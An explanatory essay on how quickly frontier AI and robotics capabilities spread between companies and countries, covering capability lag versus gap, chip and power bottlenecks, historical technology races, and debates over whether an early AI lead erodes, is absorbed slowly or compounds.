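# How fast frontier AI and robotics spread, and what physical bottlenecks slow them

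## What it means for AI capabilities to spread

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who first have it to other developers, firms, households and countries. Economists have studied it formally since the 1950s, and hybrid corn was one of the first cases. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the subject more important because a few companies build the most capable systems, and those systems may eventually do much of the work that people do now, both in offices and, through robots, in factories and warehouses.

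The first company or country to develop an AI capability might stay ahead for decades, or its rivals might have much the same capability within a year. How long the lead lasts partly determines who grows rich from AI and how long a dangerous capability stays in few hands. Here, the frontier means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. The leader is the developer, firm or country that is ahead, and the follower is the one trying to catch up.

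A company's advantage in AI is also distinct from its country's. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index. Google overtook OpenAI at the top of that index in November 2025, OpenAI regained first place in December, and Anthropic narrowly passed it in June 2026. All three companies are American, so the United States kept its lead throughout. Conversely, a company might keep the best model for years but sell access to everyone, in which case its customers abroad would receive much of the gain.

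### Building, using and running

The spread of AI can mean that more developers can build a capable model, that more organisations use AI in production, or that more places have the physical capacity to run it. These kinds of spread can happen at very different speeds.

The ability to build AI spreads when, for example, a phone maker that has always licensed its voice assistant from a rival learns to train one that is just as good. Deployment means use in production, as when an insurer's software reads incoming claims and drafts replies for staff to check. An employee trying a chatbot once does not count as deployment. Physical capacity means chips, the data centres that house them, and electricity. A chatbot that slows to a crawl at a busy hour does so because the machines running it are at capacity.

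The same distinctions apply to robots. A company that buys advanced robots must also learn to program them, maintain them and fit them into its production line, as *How do new technologies diffuse?* from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, notes. Someone also has to manufacture the robots, however good their software is.

The countries that lead in AI differ depending on whether one measures models, data centres or use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200. Data centres were more concentrated still, with 86% of global capacity in the United States and China. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate of use, despite having no frontier-level models of its own, and its lead has since grown. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts use there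 at 70.1% of the working-age population, against 17.8% worldwide. The United States, which leads in both models and infrastructure, ranked 21st at 31.3%.

Sytsma (2026) uses a similar division in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND that compares a leader and a follower on the quality of their AI, how extensively they deploy it, and the hardware they have to run it. A shorter essay with the same title applies this comparison to DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that in January 2025 appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls. Sytsma disagrees with the many observers who took the release as proof that China had caught up, arguing that such efficiency gains can close the gap in capability without closing the gap in deployment, and that they certainly do not close the gap in infrastructure. The general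 point holds, because a more efficient model does not give a country more data centres. But the claim about infrastructure is a little too strong, since a country can get more answers from the chips it already owns if each answer needs less computing.

A high test score also doesn't guarantee usable work. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's operations (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index. A follower that matched their index scores would have the same shortfall.

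Governments seem to treat building AI and using it as separate contests. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes the US as far ahead on compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run AI. Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, adoption, and integrating AI into the rest of the economy. Each country could end up leading in the area it has prioritized.

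### Adoption lag and intensity of use

Two measures from the economics of diffusion distinguish having a technology from using it. WIPO defines the first, the adoption lag, as the number of years between a technology's invention anywhere in the world and its first recorded adoption in a particular country. The lag does not measure how widely the technology spreads after that. The second measure, intensity of use, is how much people and firms use a technology once it has arrived. WIPO counts both the share of potential users who adopt the technology and how much they use it.

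Chatbots show that a country can adopt a technology as early as any other and still use very little of it. Within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people in virtually every country had tried it. The adoption lag was close to zero almost everywhere, in poor countries as well as rich ones, which had not happened with any earlier technology. Three years later, by Microsoft's estimate, fewer than one in ten people of working age used AI in some of the least developed countries of Africa and Asia. Poor internet access and a shortage of skills limited use, as did the fact that many models work best in English.

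Surveys that count users can mislead because they don't measure how much each user relies on the technology. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, note that the traditional measure of diffusion divides the number of firms that have adopted a technology by the number that could. A firm counts as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. They instead measure total use per person, which reflects both how many people use a technology and how much each of them uses it. For example, card payments per person equal the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of payments per cardholder.

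A country can rank above another by share of AI users and still get less work out of AI per worker. Suppose 60% of workers in one country use AI and each gives it 5 tasks a week, which averages 3 tasks per worker across the whole workforce. In a second country, only 20% use it, but each gives it 40 tasks a week, which averages 8 per worker, more than twice as many. Microsoft's national figures measure the share of people who use AI, so they are better evidence of how widely AI is used than of how much work it does.

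Comin and Mestieri also describe how to convert a difference in use into a difference in time. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had last produced in 1949. Its "usage lag" was therefore 41 years, even though its first power station had opened long before. Lags in years are easy to understand and can be compared across otherwise unrelated technologies. But they leave out information that is important for AI models, which improve month by month.

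### Capability lag and capability gap

The capability lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in performance between the two on a given date. Writers on AI often use the terms interchangeably.

Imagine an index of AI capability on which the frontier gains 12 points a year, or one point a month. A follower with a four-month lag scores today what the leader scored four months ago, so it sits 4 points below. Now let the frontier speed up to 24 points a year. The follower speeds up too, and still reaches every level exactly four months late. But the leader now covers 8 points in those four months, so the follower sits 8 points below. Its lag has not changed at all and its gap has doubled. For a frontier that moves at a steady pace the rule is simply

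capability gap = capability lag × speed of the frontier.

By the same rule, a follower that instead stayed 4 points behind through the acceleration would have cut its lag from four months to two. Journalists would call that catching up, although the performance gap had not changed. If the frontier stopped moving, the follower would reach the same level within four months by continuing at its existing pace.

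The pace of frontier AI progress changes over time. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The rate for models without that ability was 6 points a year. A constant four-month lag behind the frontier would mean a gap of 2 points at the older pace and nearly 5 at the newer one.

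Progress also comes in jumps, one release at a time, so the multiplication is only a rough guide. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2, whose trained parameters anyone can download, scored 51 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates that it had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. The best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so GLM-5.2 could be described as either three months or nine points behind. (The page calls the 3.4 months a gap, which shows how loosely these terms are used.) Both figures measure distance from the best released models, so the true distance is larger if a laboratory has a better model that outsiders cannot test.

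Which of the two matters depends on the purpose. A government worried about one particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, wants to know the lag, or how soon others will have it. For two firms bidding for the same contract, or an attacker and a defender on the same network, it matters who has the better system today.

A capability can reach nearly everyone while the leading developers stay far ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains this by separating two effects of cheaper training: an access effect, where more developers can afford a model of any given level, and a performance effect, where every developer gets a better model for the same money. So by the time a developer with a moderate budget reaches some ability, the biggest spender has already reached a higher one.

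### What a bottleneck can do

A bottleneck is an input whose limited supply holds back the whole process, however plentiful the other inputs are. A shortage of chips or power can protect the leader or give others time to catch up, depending on who controls the scarce input and who can get it.

A town might have several bakeries but only one flour mill. If the mill is too small, every bakery bakes less bread than it could sell. If the largest bakery has contracted for the mill's whole output, the shortage ruins the other bakeries but doesn't affect the largest. If the miller can choose customers, even the largest bakery must pay the miller's price or do what the miller wants, because it can't buy flour anywhere else.

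AI has versions of all three. Demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Such a shortage can slow everyone, but it can also change their relative positions. By the rule above, a slower frontier means a smaller capability gap for any follower whose lag stays the same.

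Shutting out followers takes something more selective, such as an export ban or a leader with enough money to buy up the supply. Sytsma describes how a leader can reach that position without government action. Scarce hardware at first limits how widely the leader can deploy its AI. But if income from that deployment pays for new capacity faster than rivals can invest, the scarcity starts to keep rivals out.

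Others gain leverage over the leader when they control an input that the leader cannot quickly replace. Analysts at the bank JPMorganChase write that Washington and Beijing have each, in some cases, restricted the other's access to essential parts of the AI supply chain. A country can therefore be ahead in AI models and still depend on its chief rival for something it needs to build or run them.

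A shortage of chips, electricity, minerals or robot parts can slow everyone, shut out only the followers, or give a supplier leverage over the leader. The same shortage can have more than one of these effects, and the mix can change. A chip shortage that slows everyone starts to shut out followers when the richest buyer reserves next year's production, and a supplier loses leverage as the leader builds its own source. Each input therefore has to be assessed for all three effects.

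There are broadly three views on whether an early lead in AI lasts. One is that it erodes, because rivals imitate, invest and find cheaper ways to get the same result. Another is that economies absorb AI slowly whoever builds the best models, because firms and public institutions take a long time to reorganise their work around a new technology. The third is that an early lead can grow, because the leader can use better AI to gain more income and hardware, and use those to build still better AI.

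## The case that technological leads erode

People who expect early leads in AI to erode see it as a powerful but otherwise ordinary technology. They think rivals will eventually close the gap, and that the main uncertainty is how long this will take. Sytsma describes this view before modelling how it could fail, and gives America's lost dominance in semiconductors as a precedent. The essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* offers electricity as another. It points out that Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity, but the balance of power between countries didn't change, and all developed countries have electricity today. The comparison only works if AI is about as important as electricity, cars or computers, which the essay assumes for the sake of argument.

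Latecomers even have some advantages. A country that copies a working design saves much of the cost of research, avoids the leader's dead ends, and can spend the savings improving the design. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called this the "advantage of backwardness". *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) says many scholars of international relations take this advantage for granted, but disputes that it still holds for advanced weapons.

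### How rivals catch up

Reading published research is probably the easiest way to learn from a rival, and leaders do it too. The mathematics behind American stealth aircraft, which radar can barely detect, came partly from the Soviet Union. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Soviet radar institute, published an improved theory of how radar waves scatter. American designers found it through a US Air Force programme that translated Soviet technical papers (Westwick, 2021, *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*).

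AI companies have become more secretive. In 2019 OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but in 2023 it disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz, Heim and Brown observed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better training methods were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Nuclear knowledge also travelled with people. British scientists and Jewish refugees from Europe worked on the American bomb, and Soviet advisers later helped China.

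A rival can also buy the product and take it apart. In 1905 Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-made warships. The Japanese exhaustively tested the foreign ships they bought and improved on them, and by 1913 they had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. A rough equivalent in AI is distillation, in which a follower sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The follower doesn't need access to the leading model's internals, though the leader can try to detect and block the questions.

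Theft can be even quicker, because a thief who copies a model's trained parameters has the model itself. Some developers give the parameters away, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, and can't take them back afterward.

### The falling cost of a given capability

Even a follower that steals nothing benefits as training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown model this in two steps. Money buys computation, at a rate that depends on the price and speed of chips. Computation then produces performance, at a rate that depends on how good the training algorithms are. If H stands for the hardware step and A for the algorithms,

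performance = A(H(money)).

Both steps improve over time, so the same money buys more performance each year. On a graph with money along the bottom and performance up the side, the access effect described earlier is the curve's shift to the left, towards lower cost, and the performance effect is its shift upwards.

Between 2006 and 2021, AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years, or rose 1.4 times a year. Over roughly the last decade of that period, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5 times a year. Together, these gains made a given result about 3.6 times cheaper each year. Actual training bills fell at a similar rate. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold fall each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost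 at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which is a roughly threefold fall each year. These figures are too old to give today's rate, but they show how quickly costs can fall.

Suppose, then, that a capability costs $1 billion to train today and that the cost falls threefold a year. After t years it costs $1 billion divided by 3^t. A developer with $10 million needs the cost to fall by a factor of 100, so

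t = ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

A developer with $100 million needs costs to fall only tenfold, which takes about 2.1 years. Having ten times as much money therefore shortens the wait by just over two years.

This calculation assumes that the follower has a fixed budget and starts from nothing, and neither is likely. If the follower's budget also triples every year, the wait for the $10 million developer halves to 2.1 years. Starting from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, can help just as much. If that model saves nine-tenths of the training cost, the remaining work costs $100 million at today's prices, and the wait is again 2.1 years. Distillation can save money in the same way. The follower also knows that the capability is possible and may know roughly how the leader achieved it, so it spends less on failed experiments.

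Secrecy slows this erosion. If the leader hides its best methods and the follower's costs fall only twofold a year, the follower's wait grows from 4.2 years to 6.6.

### Leads in weapons and machines

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a table of past races for strategic technologies, which helps in judging how long a leading AI project might stay ahead. The dates for nuclear weapons and spaceflight show how much the lag between the first developer and later ones varies.

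| Technology | First country | Second country | Some later countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (first test) | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | Britain 1952, France 1960, China 1964, India 1974, Pakistan 1998, North Korea 2006 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb (first test) | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | Britain 1957, China 1967, France 1968 |
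| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | France 1965, Japan 1970, China 1970, Britain 1971, India 1980 |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | China 2003 |

The closest rival took between four months and about four years to match the leader. Most other countries took decades or never tried, so a short lag between the top two is weak evidence of how far a technology will spread. The basic principles of the atomic bomb are now well known, but Westwick notes that many countries have not acquired one because it is hard to manufacture. Political choices and treaties have also limited its spread.

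The American lead in nuclear weapons was short partly because scientists and engineers in many countries had seen in advance how important the bomb might be and tried to build one (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Espionage shortened the lead further. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the American bomb, was confident even during the war that Soviet spies had many details of the design. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* recounts that he later urged the United States to attack Moscow before the Soviet Union could build an arsenal. The American monopoly ended partly because the United States chose not to use the bomb to preserve it, although nobody knows whether an attack would have succeeded.

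Britain tried to keep its lead in textile machinery by law. Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning frame in 1769, and from 1774 Parliament restricted exports of textile machinery. The law also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English mill, memorized the designs and left for America anyway in 1789. By the end of 1790 his machines were spinning cotton in Rhode Island, 21 years after Arkwright's patent. Britain lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept restrictions on machinery exports until 1843.

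The export ban may even have helped Britain's competitors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unstable Diffusion* says American machines were perhaps worse at first, but this hardly mattered abroad because British ones were illegal or hard to buy. American manufacturers then improved by producing at great scale. It is hard to know whether Britain would have done better by selling its machines freely, since foreign mills would have had them sooner.

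### Why a stealth fighter is hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli argue that the old cases are a poor guide to modern weapons, which are far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and a small fault in one component can ruin the whole aircraft. To show how this complexity affects imitation, they compare Germany's copying of a British battleship with China's copying of an American fighter.

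In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so powerful that it made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building battleships, and its naval leadership had held back research on turbines and long-range guns, but it still matched the Dreadnought within three to five years. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shots hit, compared with 2.3% of German shots.

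China had much more help when it began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters, and it obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. It also spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 developing an engine for its combat aircraft. Yet the J-20 entered service only in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22. The Gillis judged that it was easier to detect than the F-22 and had weaker engines.

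They explain this mainly by tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and cannot fully write down. In a modern weapons programme, thousands of engineers and skilled workers each hold a small part of it. Even the original maker can lose it. The United States once found it could no longer make Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. Imitators also need the right equipment. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them.

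Two cases are thin evidence for a general trend, and these two differ in more than complexity. Germany's steelmakers already produced better armour than Britain's, whereas China's experience of building combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. The evidence on the J-20 also ends in 2018 and comes partly from anonymous sources. Espionage seems to have helped China, too. James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official, says it saved time and resources on the J-20, according to The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter*. The Gillis don't deny that stolen designs are useful. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that imitation was still possible but had become much more difficult. The Gillis' evidence most strongly supports the narrower claim that a country needs a capable industry of its own before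 stolen designs are of much use.

### Whether an AI model is more like an aircraft or a file

A trained model is much easier to copy than an aircraft because it is a file of numbers. An exact copy works as well as the original on suitable chips, and the copier doesn't need to learn manufacturing skills such as welding titanium. The Gillis quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors on tacit knowledge: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A model's parameters are already written down, so they lack this protection.

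The ability to make the next model is more like the ability to build aircraft. A thief can't learn from the parameters how the developer prepared the data, which experiments failed, or how engineers kept tens of thousands of chips working together. Some of this knowledge is in code and documents that a thief could also copy, so it is probably easier to steal than a machinist's skill, but the rest stays with the staff. A thief who gets only the parameters can adapt the model but will fall behind again as the leader releases better ones.

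Whoever copies the file still needs chips to run it and still faces the difficulties of fitting it into a larger machine. The Gillis expect that countries will need heavy investment and a lot of trial and error to put AI into weapons, and the same is probably true of robots.

### Reaching yesterday's level

A follower can keep reaching the leader's past capabilities without ever catching up. In the earlier example, the developer with $10 million gains the $1 billion capability after 4.2 years. If the leader is still spending $1 billion by then, it gets a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start. Leaders also tend to raise their spending. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite an estimate that the largest developers were doubling their investment in training compute every two years. If the leader did that while the follower's budget stayed at $10 million, the follower's lag would grow by nearly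 four months every year.

For some tasks, an older system is good enough. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better program could add almost nothing. Where performance has a ceiling like this, followers catch up completely, although the leader may keep its customers if switching is expensive or difficult. In financial trading or a lawsuit, by contrast, a slightly better system can win most of the rewards, and a follower that is always a year behind may keep losing even as its own system improves.

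The value of a lead also depends on how much the leader can do before others catch up. In an online reading group on Bostrom's book (KatjaGrace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

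## The case that economies absorb AI slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that even very fast progress in AI might change the economy slowly. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. If they are right, a country whose models are a year behind loses little, because it will spend much longer than a year learning to use them.

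### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four steps. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. People then learn when to use the product and when to distrust it. Finally, organisations change how they divide up work, and sometimes legislators have to change the law. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last two steps to be the slowest.

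The first premise of this case is that a better method doesn't automatically produce a useful product. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but developing them took over two decades because a car practising on real roads can kill someone. Test scores don't measure this gap between method and product. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards knowledge of the law, while preparing a legal filing takes judgement and has no answer key.

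The second premise is that people take time to change their habits, even when a product is free and immediately available. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, but these figures show that many people can adopt a product without using it much.

Organisations absorb AI more slowly still, because much of the knowledge in a firm is tacit. Nobody has written down which customer always pays late or which manager really approves a purchase. An AI system has to learn these things separately in each firm, and privacy rules may stop it from using what it learned in one firm at the next.

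The last premise concerns safety. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individual people will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A tool from the software company Epic shows why caution can be sensible. It was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing had partly reflected what doctors already knew.

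The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect very rapid AI progress, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that these tools date from the 2010s, when a hospital had to buy, install and approve each one. A doctor can now consult a chatbot without anyone's permission. The sepsis tool is therefore good evidence that institutions adopt risky software slowly, but it tells us little about how quickly their staff start using AI on their own.

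Economists studying older technologies have found other reasons for slow adoption. One, listed in Bryan's teaching slides *Diffusion* (2024), is the value of waiting. Suppose a firm could spend $10 million reorganising around AI and save $4 million a year. If better software will halve the cost of reorganising by next year, waiting loses a year's savings of $4 million but cuts the cost by $5 million, so the firm should wait. Rapid progress in AI can therefore slow its adoption. Workers may also have reason to resist. Football manufacturers in Pakistan didn't adopt a more efficient way of preparing the balls because their workers, who were paid by the piece, would have lost wages while learning it and earned nothing for wasting less material.

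### Have Narayanan and Kapoor changed their view?

The original essay claimed that the argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. But its authors later acknowledged, in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, with each generation of AI systems developing a better one. At the time they thought the field was nowhere close to this.

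The exception for a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, has since moved from a footnote to the main text. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote from July, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" such a break occurs. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. They still hold that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than AI capabilities do.

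The central claim has survived, but the people who made it are less sure how long it will apply. That concession matters because their opponents mainly argue that self-improvement will come soon.

### Why electric motors took 40 years to pay off

The standard example of slow absorption is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. A late nineteenth-century factory typically had one large steam engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. When they first switched to electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, so they gained little.

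The shafts were a large part of the problem because they had to keep turning even when only a few machines were in use. Suppose a workshop has 40 machines that need one horsepower each, and turning the shafts and belts takes another 20 horsepower. When only ten machines are running, the central motor must supply 30 horsepower to do 10 horsepower of work. If each machine has its own small motor, the same work takes little more than 10.

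Giving each machine its own motor saved power, but the freedom to rearrange the factory turned out to be the larger benefit. Machines no longer had to stand where a belt from the shaft could reach them, so owners could arrange them in the order in which a product needed them, which made production lines practical. But this required new buildings and new ways of controlling the work. It also gave workers more autonomy, so firms had to hire and train differently. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, and manufacturers in many industries had to find it by experiment.

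Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but by David's account the gains from electricity barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. Factory owners with sound buildings and working steam engines had good reason to wait before replacing them.

Part of that delay doesn't apply to AI. Electricity needed new power stations and wires, while a new AI model reaches existing computers over the internet on the day of its release. The other part, the time firms took to work out a better factory, might recur.

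### The broadest user may gain more than the inventor

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has built a theory of international power on such cases. In the ChinaTalk interview *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he argues that a country can convert economic strength into military strength and influence. In the long run, economic strength depends on productivity, which grows most when many industries adopt a general-purpose technology (GPT), such as electricity or the computer. That takes many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry. By this theory, counting famous scientists, patents or research spending is a poor way to predict which country will lead.

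One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914. Germany was exporting the most advanced chemicals, and many political scientists think this is why it became a challenger to Britain. Ding thinks the less glamorous technology of interchangeable manufacturing was more important. In this method, a factory makes parts so uniform that each fits any copy of the product. American firms used it to make sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. Other countries had better research centres, but universities across the United States, many founded with grants of public land, trained practical mechanical engineers. The United States overtook Britain in productivity as well as in the size of its economy.

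Historical cases can't cleanly test this theory. The United States also had a huge home market and plentiful raw materials, which would have helped it anyway. Ding makes a similar argument about Japan, which won markets in electronics and chip components in the 1980s but trained too few software engineers and fell behind in using computers. Ding grants that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed to Japan's slowdown. These cases make it plausible that skill in using a technology is one large cause of national success, but they don't show that it is the main one.

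If Ding is even partly right, a country that invents a technology can lose its advantage without losing its technical lead. Suppose the inventor takes 25 years to spread the technology through its economy. A second country that gets it three years later but spreads it in 15 years finishes in year 18, seven years before the inventor.

This only works if the second country can get the technology. Britain's competitors could build their own textile machines, but a country that rents AI from a foreign company can lose access or face a higher price. The country that invents the technology could also be the one that uses it most widely.

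### An AI agent as a new employee

Ding's theory assumes that people must adapt a technology to each industry. AI might do some of that work itself. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, could eventually do an engineer's or accountant's job.

This suggests the best reply to the case for slow absorption. Factories had to be rebuilt for electricity because their owners had designed them around a shaft. Offices are already designed around workers who read messages, use software and follow instructions, so an agent that could do all of this could take over a job with little redesign. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects the spread of such AI workers to resemble the arrival of skilled labourers more than the spread of cars or trains. The AI Futures Project forecasters similarly compare people consulting today's chatbots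 to a lawyer consulting a paralegal.

Replacing an employee with an AI agent would resemble replacing a factory's steam engine with a single electric motor, which was easy but gained little. But power was a small part of most factories' costs, whereas wages are one of the largest costs in many businesses. A firm that replaced costly labour with cheap software would therefore gain a lot even if it changed nothing else. It could also copy an agent that had learned the firm's unwritten rules, which it can't do with an experienced employee.

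The reply depends on the agent doing the *whole* job. If it does nine-tenths of the job, someone has to split the work, check the agent's part and do the rest, so the firm still has to redesign how it operates. Binder's argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems are not close to it. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. The models Hong tested also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Slow adoption of today's AI is therefore only weak evidence about how quickly firms would adopt an agent that met that standard.

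Evidence on present use is also hard to interpret. The AI Futures Project forecasters cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys almost certainly measured different things.

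### Where the comparison holds

The new-employee comparison fits work that people do entirely on a computer, where mistakes are easy to find and undo, and where one firm can decide to change. Much software development is like this, as are translation and bookkeeping. The AI Futures Project forecasters argue that the boldest adopters set the pace. This is likely where bold firms can take customers from cautious ones, because competition then speeds up adoption.

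It fits badly where the slow step lies outside the job. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. If AI cut discovery to a day, a more than thousandfold improvement, the whole process would still take eight years, only a third less than before. More researchers, human or artificial, wouldn't help patients in a trial get better any sooner. Kapoor and colleagues also use clinical trials as an example, but they treat the delay as a problem to work on. Regulators might, for instance, accept more testing by computer simulation.

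A different obstacle in air traffic control is that no competitor more willing to modernize can take over the airspace. The system still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. In lawsuits, both sides may use AI to write more and better arguments, leaving the court with more to read and neither side better off.

Physical work is harder to automate than office work because an AI needs a robot body to do it, and often a modified building. The AI Futures Project forecasters agree that industry has more barriers than office work, but they expect AI to help overcome them. They also dispute that driving is inherently slow to learn, since teenagers learn it in a few months. An AI that learned as efficiently would need much less practice, although regulators would probably still want a long safety record before allowing it on every road.

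### What a few years of delay would change

Binder accepts that integrating AGI would take time but argues that this would at worst postpone rapid growth. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a further delay of a few years makes little difference to the forecast. The argument seems right about whether rapid growth happens at all, if the remaining obstacles are temporary.

A few years' difference in how quickly countries integrate AGI could decide which one leads. If they all take five years, their order stays the same, but a country that takes three gets a two-year head start on one that takes five. That head start matters more the faster economies grow afterwards. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, in which case two years would mean four times the production.

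Some advantages of AI don't depend on the wider economy. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, while the AI Futures Project forecasters expect armed forces, governments and AI companies to be the most important adopters. An AI company can use its own agents for research without waiting for hospitals or factories to change.

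## The case that an early lead can grow

If a company's AI agents do its research, an early lead may help it get further ahead. Nick Bostrom calls the most extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, in which one project's technological and other advantages are enough for "complete world domination". A project could have this advantage without using it. According to KatjaGrace's summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks separately whether such a project would form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

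The argument depends mainly on how fast AI improves, because faster progress turns the same lag into a larger gap in capability. If two AI projects each double their capability every year and one is six months behind, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If both double it every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. So a second project could begin its own rapid growth before the first has finished and still be too far behind to compete.

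In the same reading group, Christiano objected that a small project would have to outcompete the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive, which seemed conceivable but unlikely. A large country would need a much smaller increase because it starts with a much larger share of the world's output.

### Whether gradual progress could be enough

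Sytsma cites the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that even gradual progress could produce a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo thought that an industrial-era country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered them. If AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years, and technological leads of that length are fairly common. Kokotajlo also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, so a company might keep its secrets long enough to gain such an advantage.

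Kokotajlo later found that this argument mistakenly treated a lead in secret ideas as a lead in time. A fixed stock of secret ideas, like any fixed capability gap, gives a shorter lead as progress speeds up. If rivals start finding ideas ten times faster, the leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead, which is unlikely if most of its progress comes from research that everyone can read. Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of a few months might be enough, but the corrected argument gives much less reason to expect the lead to last.

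Besides relying on secrecy, a leader could stay ahead by earning more from AI than its rivals do and spending the money on extending its lead.

### Three gaps between a leader and a follower

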